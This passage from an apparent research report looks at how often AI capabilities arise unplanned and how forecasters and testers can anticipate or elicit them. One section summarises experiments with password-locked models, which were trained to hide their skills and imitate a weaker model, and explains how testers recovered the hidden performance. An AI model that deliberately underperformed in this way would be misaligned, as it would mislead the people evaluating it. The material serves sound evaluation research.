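The share also depends on what counts as one capability, even when the facts about AI stay the same. If step-by-step reasoning were split into five rows, for arithmetic, algebra, logic puzzles, planning and science questions, by-products since 2017 would rise from six of 15 to ten of 19, or 53%. Splitting competition mathematics into five branches instead would lower the share to six of 19, or 32%.

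Historians of science have the same difficulty. In *Serendipity*, Yaqub (2016) traces a chain of discoveries that began with a Peruvian tree bark used against fever. Chemists trying to make its active ingredient, quinine, accidentally made a synthetic dye. Dyes that stained bacteria suggested drugs that could kill them, and the chain eventually led to penicillin. Yaqub finds eight lucky discoveries in it, "perhaps more depending on how one is to count".

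Several rows also share a cause. The 21 capabilities come from about 17 systems, and GPT-3 alone accounts for three of the capabilities. All three strict accidents appeared in two OpenAI models announced within nine months of each other, both trained to predict the next token in material from the internet. All three may reflect a single surprise about what such training can do. Cases that share a cause carry less information than independent ones. If the 15 rows since 2017 carry only as much information as five independent cases, two of them by-products, the 90% interval widens from 23–61% to 15–73%.

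People remember surprises better than plans, which probably raises the share of by-products in the table. News stories and academic papers cover a model that unexpectedly writes code, but not a spam filter that works as intended. The table includes a few famous planned projects but leaves out thousands of ordinary ones, such as systems that read postcodes or recommend films. It also omits some by-products, including the object detectors in the scene network and GPT-4o's copying of the user's voice. Adding those two would give eight by-products in 23 cases, or 35%. Adding 20 ordinary products to the original table instead would lower the share to 15%.

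Surprising stories can also become exaggerated as people retell them. Yaqub started from examples collected by the sociologist Robert K. Merton, who acknowledged that many were understated, exaggerated or apocryphal. Merton wrote reminders in the margins to check them, but most of the checks were never completed. The claim that a Google model taught itself Bengali is similarly unreliable.

Makers have reasons to describe a result as planned or as unplanned. Yaqub notes that scientists may play down luck for fear of looking less competent, and that journal articles tend to make a messy investigation look tidy. A company can likewise present a lucky result as strategy. But a company whose model is dangerous may prefer to call the danger a side effect, and an unplanned skill makes a model sound more impressive. The scores for image transformation, video reasoning, finding flaws and building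 exploits depend heavily on what the makers said about their own work. If OpenAI and Google did aim for the first two, the number of by-products since 2017 drops from six of 15 to four.

Finally, the table includes only abilities that appeared. It leaves out failures such as the attempts to repeat TD-Gammon's success in other games. It also leaves out side effects that developers hoped for but didn't get, such as the better programming that OpenAI expected from training on English before code. The count can therefore be used to estimate how likely an existing capability is to be a by-product, but not how likely developers are to get what they aim for, or how many of the thousands of tasks described on the web a model will learn.

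### Accidents in science and medicine

Researchers have also tried to measure how often other fields make discoveries by accident. They usually call this serendipity, after an old tale in which three princes of Serendip keep finding things they were not looking for. The word covers several different situations. Yaqub distinguishes four, according to whether the researchers were looking for something in particular and which problem they ended up solving:

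| Type | What happened | Example | Closest case in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walpolian | A search for one thing solved a different problem | Viagra, which Pfizer was developing for angina | DALL·E's image transformations |
| Mertonian | A search reached its own goal by an unexpected route | Vulcanised rubber, after Charles Goodyear let rubber and sulphur touch a hot stove | TD-Gammon's backgammon openings |
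| Bushian | Open-ended research solved an existing problem | Saccharin, after a chemist studying sugar noticed a sweet taste on his hands | GPT-3's programming |
| Stephanian | Open-ended research produced an answer to a later problem | Safety glass, after a coated flask broke but held together | None in the table |

Mertonian discoveries are not by-products in this report's sense, because the researchers found what they were looking for. A study of serendipity may still count them, which raises its total. Whether a discovery seems targeted can also depend on the period a historian looks at. Goodyear had spent a decade searching for a way to make rubber withstand heat, but his accident looks like untargeted luck when viewed in isolation.

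Yaqub gives no rate for any of the four types. The collection contains 110 examples that somebody had called serendipitous, and no ordinary discoveries to compare them with. Four other studies do give rates:

- Hargrave-Thomas, Yu and Reynisson (2012), in *Serendipity in anticancer drug discovery*, looked through three books and an article for drugs whose discovery involved both a chance event and someone who recognised its value. They compared the result with a database of all 1,437 small-molecule drugs on the market.
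- Nagaoka and Walsh (2009), in *The R&D process in the US and Japan*, surveyed inventors about patented inventions and asked whether each was the goal of a research project, an expected by-product or an unexpected one.
- Aslan, Yaqub and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpectedness in medical research*, compared the subjects of more than 90,000 grants from the US National Institutes of Health with the subjects of the 1.2 million publications that came out of them.
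- Campanario (1996), whose results appear in *Measuring impact in research evaluations* (2014), read commentaries that scientists had written about their own highly cited papers.

| Study | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Campanario | Papers whose authors mentioned some kind of serendipity | 17 of 205 (8.3%) |
| Hargrave-Thomas and colleagues | Drugs discovered with the help of chance | 84 of 1,437 (5.8%) |
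| The same | Those drugs and their chemical derivatives | 347 of 1,437 (24.1%) |
| The same | Cancer drugs, including derivatives | 31 of 88 (35.2%) |
| Nagaoka and Walsh | Inventions that were unexpected by-products | Japan 3.5%, US 12% |
| The same | Inventions that were by-products of either kind | Japan 26.5%, US 24% |
| Aslan and colleagues | Publications with no subject in common with the grant | 13% |
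| The same | Publications with at least one subject not in the grant | 70% |

Most of the spread comes from definitions. The rate for drugs quadruples when Hargrave-Thomas and colleagues add derivatives, which are drugs with a similar structure that treat the same condition. Penicillin has 21 derivatives. Chemists generally developed these on purpose, once they knew the original worked. Counting them as serendipitous is like counting Codex as an accident because GPT-3's ability to program was accidental. Of the 31 cancer drugs counted as serendipitous, 13 were original discoveries. Counting only those lowers the rate for cancer drugs from 35% to 15%.

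Even the 5.8% is uncertain. It may be too high, because the researchers drew on authors who were looking for lucky discoveries. One of the books was called *Happy Accidents*. But the researchers had only four sources, and they argue that the true rate is higher because scientists don't always report the part that chance played. Their study still has an advantage over the AI count, because its list of all drugs came from a database that was unrelated to how the drugs were discovered.

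The patent survey's categories are the closest to this report's. By-products made up about a quarter of inventions in both the US and Japan, but American inventors were more than three times as likely as Japanese inventors to call the result unexpected. This may be partly because American companies do more exploratory research. In the US, 24% of projects aimed to strengthen a firm's general technology rather than a particular line of business, compared with 8% in Japan. Inventors in the two countries may also differ in how readily they admit to being surprised. It seems easier to establish consistently whether a result was a target than whether anyone expected it.

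More than a fifth of the inventions did not come from a research project. Among those that did, about a third in each country were by-products, close to the 30% estimate for AI over the whole period. The similarity may be a coincidence, since most patents cover something much smaller than learning to program.

The medical study shows how much a rate can change when the same data are counted differently. Aslan and colleagues trained a program to label publications with the subject categories that the funding agency uses for its grants. A paper on cancer and diabetes from a cancer grant would count as partly unexpected. By that standard, 70% of publications are at least partly unexpected, but only 13% have no subject in common with their grant. Merging similar categories lowers these figures to 58% and 11%. The researchers also acknowledge that a subject missing from the grant may not have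 surprised the scientists it funded.

Surprises are even more common in single experiments. Foresight Institute's *Learning from science* quotes a magazine article about Kevin Dunbar, who observed scientists in their laboratories and found that more than half of their data was unexpected, and over 75% in some laboratories. Most of those results contradicted a theory but did not lead to a discovery. A similar count for AI would have to include every training run that turned out worse than planned.

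Outside AI, the narrowest definitions count only discoveries that were both unplanned and surprising, and they give rates between about 4% and 15%. Strict accidents make up 14% of the AI table over the whole period and 20% of its entries since 2017. AI may be somewhat more prone to accidents than other fields, because a model trained on general text learns thousands of things at once, while a chemist usually tests one compound for one purpose. But famous surprises are probably overrepresented in the AI table, and that alone could account for the difference. A fairer comparison would need a list of AI capabilities compiled by someone who didn't know how they would arise. The closest available list is the set of tasks in surveys that asked experts to predict AI progress.

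## Forecasting abilities that no one has aimed at

A forecaster can use the rate at which past abilities appeared unplanned to estimate how many new ones will be unplanned, but not to predict what they will be. People try to predict three things about a future model, and some are much harder to predict than others.

| Forecast | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | How well will the next model predict text? | Few, because loss follows a smooth curve |
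| Score on a named benchmark | What share of these maths problems will it solve? | Scores can stay near zero and then climb quickly |
| New abilities | What will it do that no earlier model could? | Nobody has a list of the possible answers |

### A smooth average and jumpy parts

Training loss is the average penalty, −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. It falls as a power law:

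L = c × C^(−γ)

Here C is the amount of computing used for training, and c and γ are constants that researchers fit to smaller models. As an invented example, suppose γ is 0.05 and a model has a loss of 2.50. Ten times the computing multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, which gives 2.23. Another factor of ten gives 1.99.

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) report in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that real models stay very close to such a curve over several orders of magnitude, as long as developers increase model size, data and computing together. A company can therefore spend heavily on a larger model and be fairly sure that the model will predict text better, but it does not know which abilities the model will have.

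A model's average loss can be easier to predict than any single skill, because the average can change smoothly while individual skills jump. Suppose that one token in 100,000 depends on some skill, and that learning the skill cuts the loss on those tokens from 5 to 1. The average loss falls by 0.00004, too little to notice on a graph. GPT-3's leap in three-digit addition left the curve of average loss smooth. One family of Google models barely improved at writing programs as they grew a hundredfold, then their score rose from 6% to 13% when the size doubled.

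Researchers had thought to test addition and programming, but Ganguli and colleagues argue that whole areas of competence can stay unknown even after training, until a user happens to type the right input. They tried language models as recommendation systems, a use that researchers had hardly studied, and found that larger models did the job increasingly well with very little relevant training data. Players of AI Dungeon found that the right inputs would get the fantasy game to produce text on any topic, which gave them general access to GPT-3.

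*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) adapts computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt's general definition of emergence, in which a change in quantity produces a change in kind. The idea goes back to *More Is Different*, a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson. Uranium is the usual example. A small amount does nothing remarkable, but enough of it packed closely together sustains a nuclear reaction. Someone who had measured only small lumps could not have predicted the reaction by extending a graph, because they would not have been plotting it. AI forecasters have the same problem with abilities that nobody measures yet.

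### The dispute over emergent abilities

Wei and colleagues collected abilities that larger language models have and smaller ones lack. On their graphs, accuracy stays near chance up to some model size and then rises well above it. They found this pattern in unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian and dozens of other tasks. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, reports that a list from this work has 137 entries.

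It is risky to forecast that language models will never be able to do something. GPT-3, for example, did no better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. OpenAI suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance with the same basic design and about three times as many parameters.

The size at which an ability appears also varies between models. On 14 tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance while GPT-3, with 175 billion, did not. Better training data may explain this. A forecaster who finds the threshold for one family of models cannot assume that it holds for another.

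Wei and colleagues also made a rough forecast when they called tasks that models still failed at "prime candidates for future emergence", and mentioned chess and hard mathematics. An OpenAI model was playing club-level chess 15 months later, and reasoning models mastered competition mathematics in 2024 and 2025. But developers trained models specifically for the mathematics and very probably included many chess games in the training data, so greater scale only partly explains these gains.

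Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of the jumps come from harsh scoring. Suppose that an answer is ten tokens long and counts only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰:

| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
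|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

The model improves steadily between 0.80 and 0.95, but its score on whole answers rises more than fivefold. Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model in the top row gets about one answer in 1,000 right, so on a test of 100 questions it will score zero about nine times in ten and seem to have no ability.

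Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on arithmetic with models from the GPT-3 family. They rescored the same answers by counting how many tokens would have to change to correct each one, and the jump became a steady improvement. When they kept the original, harsher score but used many more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. They also examined the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, and found that over 92% of them appeared under just two scoring rules. One requires an exact match, and the other gives credit on a multiple-choice question only if the option the model rates most probable is correct. They also made abilities seem to emerge in image networks by choosing a harsh score for something that was improving smoothly.

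Wei and colleagues had already seen part of this in six of their tasks, where small models gave the right answers steadily higher probabilities as model size increased, while their scores stayed near chance. They considered this an incomplete explanation because it did not let them predict when scores would start to rise.

Later experiments found jumps that remain under continuous scoring. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) measured the probability that models gave to the right option in two sets of exam questions. Like accuracy, it stayed at the level of guessing for much of training and then climbed. They also questioned the Brier score, a continuous measure that Schaeffer and colleagues had used. It adds up the squared errors in the probabilities for all the options, so lower is better, but it can improve when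 a model gets no better at picking the right answer. A model that gives 70% to a random option out of four, and 10% to each of the others, averages 1.02. A model that gives 25% to every option scores 0.75, though it is also only guessing.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports sudden changes in several continuous measures at the same point in training. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on how neural networks work, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude that the choice of score explains some but not all of the reported jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues likewise wrote only that some claimed emergent abilities were mirages, and did not rule out real ones.

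A jump in a model's score can matter even when it comes from scoring that gives no partial credit. Someone who wants to take over a computer needs the whole exploit to work and gains nothing from completing 95% of it.

Schaeffer and colleagues' argument bears on whether an ability could have been predicted, not on whether anyone targeted it. GPT-3's addition improves steadily under their scoring, but there is no record that OpenAI chose any data to teach it addition. If a score that gives partial credit rises steadily in small models, a forecaster could have predicted the ability, but only after thinking to test for it.

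### Predicting an ability that has a name

Researchers have tried several ways of predicting a named ability before a model has it.

The simplest method uses the training loss. Du and colleagues trained more than 30 models, with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters, on the same English and Chinese text. Models with the same loss got about the same scores on 12 tasks, whatever their size. On eight tasks the scores improved from the start. On the other four, which were exam questions and school mathematics in each language, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2.

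If loss is predictable and the threshold is known, a forecaster can work out when the ability will arrive. In the invented example above, a model with a loss of 2.50 would reach 2.2 with about 13 times as much compute. But Du and colleagues found the threshold only by training models past it, so they have no forecast error to report. The figure of 2.2 also applies only to their own text, tokens and network design, and other developers' losses are on different scales.

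Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, looked for the threshold from below. They describe a model's score with a bent line:

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

When the loss, L, is above E, the model scores B, the level of guessing. Below E the score rises in a straight line with slope A. They found that fine-tuning a model on a task moves the bend, E, towards weaker models, and that more fine-tuning data moves it further. So they fine-tuned weak models on different amounts of data, D, and fitted a curve to the position of the bend:

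E(D) = k × (log D)^a + m

They then extended the curve down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. This gave a forecast of when a model without fine-tuning would start to beat guessing.

On four benchmarks the forecasts were within 0.1 of the true loss, and often much closer. An error of 0.1 is larger than it sounds, because with the invented exponent above, lowering the loss from 2.2 to 2.1 takes about 2.5 times the computing. In the best cases the method predicted abilities that needed four times as much computing as the models used to make the forecasts. Kearns (2025) reports in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the computing behind the largest language models has grown tenfold every 1.2 years since the transformer appeared. At that pace, a fourfold increase takes about nine months.

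Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, analyzed the published scores of 77 models from 21 families on standard benchmarks instead of training new models. One number per model, roughly its general ability, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in scores, and three numbers accounted for about 97%. Within a family, general ability rose linearly with the logarithm of computing, but families differed in how much ability they got from the same amount of computing.

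They then related a harder task to these numbers, S, through an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(β·S + α))

As the exponent β·S + α rises from −4 to −2, 0, 2 and 4, the score rises from 2% to 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. Someone who had tested only the models at −2 and 2 would report a leap. With many models in between, Ruan and colleagues found that several supposedly emergent abilities followed the curve, and they could predict these abilities using only models smaller than Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter version. They also predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent from models weaker than GPT-3.5. Most of these tests used existing models that had been left out of the fitting, which is easier than forecasting models that nobody has built. To allow a fairer test, they published their fitted curves in advance and promised to check them against later models.

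Kearns objects that the main number is largely a proxy for a model's size, and that the method fits its original benchmarks too closely. An alternative that separates size from ability and allows for errors in the benchmarks was more accurate on tests that neither method had been fitted to. The close fit is a concern for anyone forecasting an unfamiliar skill, because such a skill will resemble the original benchmarks least.

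Other researchers watch a single training run for early signs. Barez and colleagues note that nearly all such evidence is retrospective, because researchers first learn how a finished model works internally and then look for traces of this in earlier saved copies. Howe (2026) made real forecasts in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, though on a very small scale. The ability being forecast was continuing a repeated sequence, which depends on induction heads and on a simpler head that forms before them and records the previous token.

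Howe trained 30 small transformers that differed only in their random starting weights. They acquired the ability after between 5,650 and 7,400 steps. The simpler head appeared first in every run, by a median of 975 steps, or about 15% of the training time. Forecasts based on when it appeared had an interval 300 steps wide, compared with 1,750 for the whole range, and were right for all 15 held-out runs. The loss curve was just as good at predicting the order in which the runs would acquire the ability, but it gave only 50 steps' warning, so it was detecting the ability as it arrived.

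Howe fixed the rule before testing it on new runs. It was right in all 10 runs with a wider network and in nine of 10 with a different artificial language. The rule would have failed if the learning rate or batch size had changed, because those changes lengthened or shortened the gap between the simpler head forming and the ability arriving. A proportional rule, which predicted that the ability would arrive at about 1.19 times the step at which the simpler head formed, was right in all five further runs.

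The method can also fail badly. Howe designed a language in which the simpler head was useful on its own, then made it impossible for the networks to learn the full ability. The alarm still went off in all 10 runs. Requiring a second sign, a small improvement in the model's behaviour, removed the false alarms. These results cover only one ability, whose precursor researchers had known about since 2022. The precursors of most abilities that worry people are unknown, and a company training its largest model gets one run rather than 30.

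Each of these methods requires the forecaster to name a task first. Du and colleagues needed test questions, Snell and colleagues needed examples to train on, and Howe needed to know which part of the network to watch. The methods would have been useful only to someone who already suspected in 2019 that GPT-3 would write programs.

### What experts expected in 2016

Expert surveys can partly test whether unplanned abilities are harder to foresee. In 2016 Katja Grace, John Salvatier and colleagues asked 352 machine-learning researchers when AI would be able to do each of 32 tasks, and published the answers in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They chose the tasks before anyone knew whether specialised or general systems would do them first, so their list avoids some of the hindsight in the count of 21 capabilities.

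AI has since done each of these seven tasks, or come close enough to put a date on it. The forecast is the year by which the median researcher gave AI a 50% chance of doing the task.

| Task | Forecast | Done | System | Years early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winning at poker against top players | 2020 | 2019 | Pluribus, purpose-built | 1 |
| Transcribing speech despite noise and accents | 2024 | 2022 | Whisper, purpose-built | 2 |
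| Beating top StarCraft II players | 2022 | 2019 | AlphaStar, purpose-built | 3 |
| Beating professional testers at Atari games | 2025 | 2020 | Agent57, purpose-built | 5 |
| Writing simple Python programs | 2024 | 2021 | Codex, a language model with extra training on code | 3 |
| Writing a high-school history essay that earns high marks | 2026 | 2023 | GPT-4, general | 3 |
| Matching the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | 2025 | DeepSeekMath-V2, a language model with extra training on proofs | 25 |

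The four purpose-built systems arrived a median of 2.5 years early, hardly different from the median of 3 years for the three that grew out of general language models. The means are further apart, at about 3 and 10 years, but only because of the Putnam competition.

Seven cases are far too few to settle anything. Even if all three errors for general models had been larger than all four for purpose-built systems, chance alone would produce that arrangement once in 35 times. The dates are also debatable, because AlphaStar outranked 99.8% of active players but did not clearly beat the very best, and Agent57 played 57 Atari games rather than all of them. Only the essay looks like an unplanned ability, since OpenAI trained Codex to program and DeepSeek trained its model to prove theorems. The table therefore compares two kinds of system much better than it compares planned with unplanned abilities.

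It also makes the researchers look more pessimistic than they were, because a task forecast for 2050 can enter the table now only if AI did it early. Some predictions were too optimistic. The median researcher expected AI to beat the best human players at the video game Angry Birds by about 2019 and robots to fold laundry as well as a shop assistant by about 2022, and neither happened on time.

The list's omissions may be more informative. Of the 15 capabilities in the count that date from 2017 or later, only coding and competition mathematics clearly match any of the 32 tasks. Conversation matches in part, since the survey asked about telephone banking. The other 12, including drawing pictures from descriptions, predicting protein structures and finding software flaws, were not on the list, though developers had planned several of them. Grace and colleagues were not trying to list everything,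 and the count favours surprising abilities, so 12 out of 15 probably overstates how often such a list would miss a new capability. Still, a careful list of what AI might do next missed most of what people found notable over the following ten years.

### Recent forecasts

Forecasters have not done well lately even at predicting progress on named tasks that developers were openly working on. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) and the general public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders came closest but were slightly too optimistic.

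Todd's forecast was more bullish than most but still far too low. Todd expected models to solve 32% of the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but they had reached 94% by September. The S-shaped curve relating a model's general ability to its score helps explain such a large miss. Scores change fastest in the middle of the curve, so a moderate error in estimating ability can lead to a very large error in predicting the score.

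The leaders may have done better because they knew what their companies planned to train. Or they may just have been habitual optimists in a period when optimistic forecasts tended to be right, and 18 months is too short to tell which. Knowing the plans would in any case help much less in forecasting by-products.

Todd's scoring covers benchmarks and money, because those are what people made predictions about, and it can't include anything that no one thought to forecast.

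### Using a by-product rate

Since 2017, roughly half of notable new capabilities have been by-products and perhaps a quarter have been strict accidents. A forecaster can turn the first of these figures into a number of missing items. If a share r of new abilities will be by-products, then:

unplanned abilities = planned abilities × r ÷ (1 − r)

Suppose developers' plans suggest six notable new abilities over the next few years. An r of 41% implies about four more that nobody is aiming for, and an r of 59% implies about nine. The far ends of the two 90% intervals, 23% and 77%, imply about two and 20. The range is too wide for the exact figure to matter much, but a forecast of only the six planned abilities is almost certainly incomplete. The six should include only abilities the forecaster expects to work, because the count used to estimate r leaves out failed projects.

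The rate says nothing about any particular ability. A by-product share of 41% does not give the next model a 41% chance of being able to design a virus or manipulate a market. For that the forecaster has to look at the ability itself, and three questions help:

- Does the training data contain people doing it? Translation, chess and worked solutions were all in the text before models could produce them.
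- Does it share most of its steps with something developers are already training? Building exploits has a great deal in common with ordinary programming.
- Does it need a long series of correct steps? If so, the success rate may stay near zero and then rise quickly, and the accuracy of each step is a better early sign than the share of finished attempts.

Going through these questions should move some abilities from the unlisted group to the listed one, because seven of the ten full or partial by-products in the count had been at least partly foreseen.

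Forecasters should reserve some probability for abilities that no one has listed. The count includes three strict accidents in the ten years from 2017 to 2026. If they came at a steady rate of 0.3 a year, the chance of at least one in any given year would be 1 − e^(−0.3), or about 26%. In fact they came close together, and all three were famous; less conspicuous accidents must be more common. Even so, a figure near 26% is a better starting point than zero for a question such as "Will a model released next year have an important ability that no published forecast mentioned?"

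Forecasters should also revise their expectations as soon as a useful unintended ability appears. Developers may soon start training for it, as they did with coding and video puzzles, so a trend fitted to earlier data will probably underestimate how fast the ability improves afterward.

Forecasters could test this advice by leaving a numbered space for unlisted abilities in each forecast. A year later, someone who has not read the forecast could list the ten most important new AI abilities, and the forecaster could count how many were missing from the forecast. After a few years, these counts would give a better estimate of how often forecasts miss important abilities than a table compiled in hindsight.

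## Finding abilities a model already has

Once a model exists, people can test its abilities instead of forecasting them. They usually have tests for the abilities that developers aimed at, but not for ones that nobody expected. A model may also fail a suitable test because of a poor prompt. GPT-3, for example, often failed at multiplication until users had it write out the steps.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it does the task well with the prompts a tester uses. It possesses the capability if at least one reasonable prompt would make it do the task well. A prompt is not reasonable if it supplies the skill itself, for instance by including a French dictionary in a test of translating French words. A tester who doesn't know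 a prompt that works will miss a capability the model possesses.

### How long discovery took

Outside users often noticed unexpected abilities quickly:

| Capability | Outsiders got access | First outside report |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning in GPT-3 | July 2020 | Within a few weeks |
| Protein complexes in AlphaFold 2 | July 2021 | Within days |
| Chess in GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | 18 September 2023 | The same evening |
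| Visual puzzles in Veo 3 | July 2025 | After about two months |

Accuracy figures for step-by-step reasoning came 18 months after the first reports of it, so a developer who relied on published research would have underestimated GPT-3 for all that time.

These delays are probably shorter than typical ones. An ability that nobody has found yet can't appear in the table, however long ago the model came out. All four systems were also famous, and far more people can recognise a good game of chess than an unusual skill in, say, chemistry.

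### Gains after training

People can also get much more out of a finished model by changing how they use it. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed the methods available at the time and sorted them into five kinds. To compare gains on different benchmarks, they converted each into a compute-equivalent gain:

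compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C

The gain from an improvement is C′/C, where C is the computing used to train the model and C′ is the computing that would have been needed to train a model that did equally well without the improvement. For example, researchers fine-tuned Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on several benchmarks. Training GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing, so the gain was more than 20.

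| Kind of improvement | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer | More than 20 | 0.1% of the original training |
| Prompting | A few solved examples in the prompt | More than 26 on one set of language tests | 5 to 50 times the computing per answer |
| Scaffolding: a program that coordinates several copies of a model | An agent that writes code | More than 10 | About 80 times the computing per answer |
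| Choosing among solutions | A second model picks the best of 100 answers | More than 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% of the original training, and 200 times the computing per answer |
| Better data for fine-tuning | Carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 in science, more than 67 in mathematics | 10% of the original training |

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and did not have high confidence in any single estimate. A gain of 20 on one benchmark doesn't mean a model is as good overall as one trained with 20 times the compute.

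Only some of these gains come from abilities the model already had. A search engine supplies facts the model never learned, and extensive fine-tuning can teach new skills. Prompting is the clearest case of elicitation because it leaves the weights unchanged.

The figures are now mainly of historical interest. Developers have since trained models to use tools and to reason at length before answering, so an ordinary test in 2026 already includes much of what testers had to add in 2023. A model's best score is still higher than its usual one, by an amount that depends heavily on the test.

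*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap at the UK's AI Security Institute. The researchers gave six OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, far more tokens than testers usually allow. When the record of a model's work grew too long, the model summarised the earlier parts and carried on. It could also submit new answers after its first.

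| Benchmark | Usual limit, in tokens | New limit | Gain in points from the higher limit | Gain in points from first to best submission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| TerminalBench (tasks at a computer's command line) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
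| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The two gains overlap, so they should not be added. The two large gains from higher limits are also uncertain by 10 or 11 points either way, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems.

The last column counts a model's best submission, even if the model later replaced it with a worse one. This measure is fair only when someone can recognise the right answer. In half the runs, the researchers told the model whether each answer was correct. With this feedback, resubmitting added 25.2 points on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 9.3 without it. Someone attacking a computer gets this feedback automatically, because the exploit either works or doesn't, but a patient asking for medical advice doesn't get it.

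Low token limits may understate the abilities of newer models more than those of older ones. As token budgets grew on FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving early, while most of the newer ones kept improving. McFadyen and colleagues also examined earlier results from capture-the-flag security challenges, where all ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. Those scores are therefore lower bounds, and it is unknown how much higher the models could score.

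### Hiding a known ability

When a model scores low on a test, the tester usually can't tell whether the model lacks the skill or the test failed to bring it out. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding skills they knew a model had. They trained a capable model to answer as well as it could when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the full skill without the password.

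For tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, fine-tuning on a single good answer was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries little information. Training on one subject usually recovered performance in others too, even when each subject had its own password.

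The quality of the examples mattered more than the quantity. When the researchers used answers from a mediocre model, the locked model surpassed that model but often stayed well short of its own full ability, however many answers they added. On another task, explaining what is wrong with a piece of code, even good examples never restored full performance. This is a problem for anyone testing a model that may be better than every available expert, because nobody can write the good examples.

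A tester who can't write good answers may still be able to mark them, so Greenblatt and colleagues tried reinforcement learning with only right-or-wrong marks as the reward. This recovered most of the locked model's skill at writing and criticising code. It worked less well in mathematics, where the locked model imitated a model that almost never solved a problem, so training had few successes to reinforce. It failed when the locked model produced random text.

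Real hidden abilities may be harder to find than the ones in these experiments. The researchers had trained their models to be good at the tasks before locking them, which probably made the skills easier to unlock. In a small experiment with models that had been locked from the start of training, unlocking took two to four times as many examples. The researchers also did not test models that a developer had deliberately made resistant to fine-tuning. And they always knew which skill they were looking for, while someone testing for unintended abilities does not.

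### Whether reinforcement learning creates skill

If reinforcement learning only brings out skills that a model gained in pretraining, a thorough test of the base model could show in advance what the finished model will be able to do. If reinforcement learning creates new skills, testers have to test the model again after each round of training.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, to compare models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one science and mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts.

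An invented example shows how training can raise one score and lower the other. Suppose a test has two problems:

| | Base model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving problem A in one attempt | 10% | 90% |
| Chance of solving problem B in one attempt | 2% | 0% |
| Average pass@1 | 6% | 45% |
| Average pass@256 | 99.7% | 50% |

The trained model is far more useful, but it has lost an ability that the base model had. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning made models better at finding solutions they could already produce, but did not add new ones. Training a small model on a stronger model's written solutions did add new ones. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) supports their view of reinforcement learning, because it matched the results of reinforcement learning without any training, by choosing better among a base model's possible outputs.

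Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, object that a model with hundreds of attempts can reach a right answer by bad reasoning. When they had another AI model check the reasoning as well as the answer, the trained model did better than the base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024. But lucky guesses can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues also found their pattern in programming, where guessing rarely works. They also read the base model's solutions to 25 school mathematics problems that it seldom solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them.

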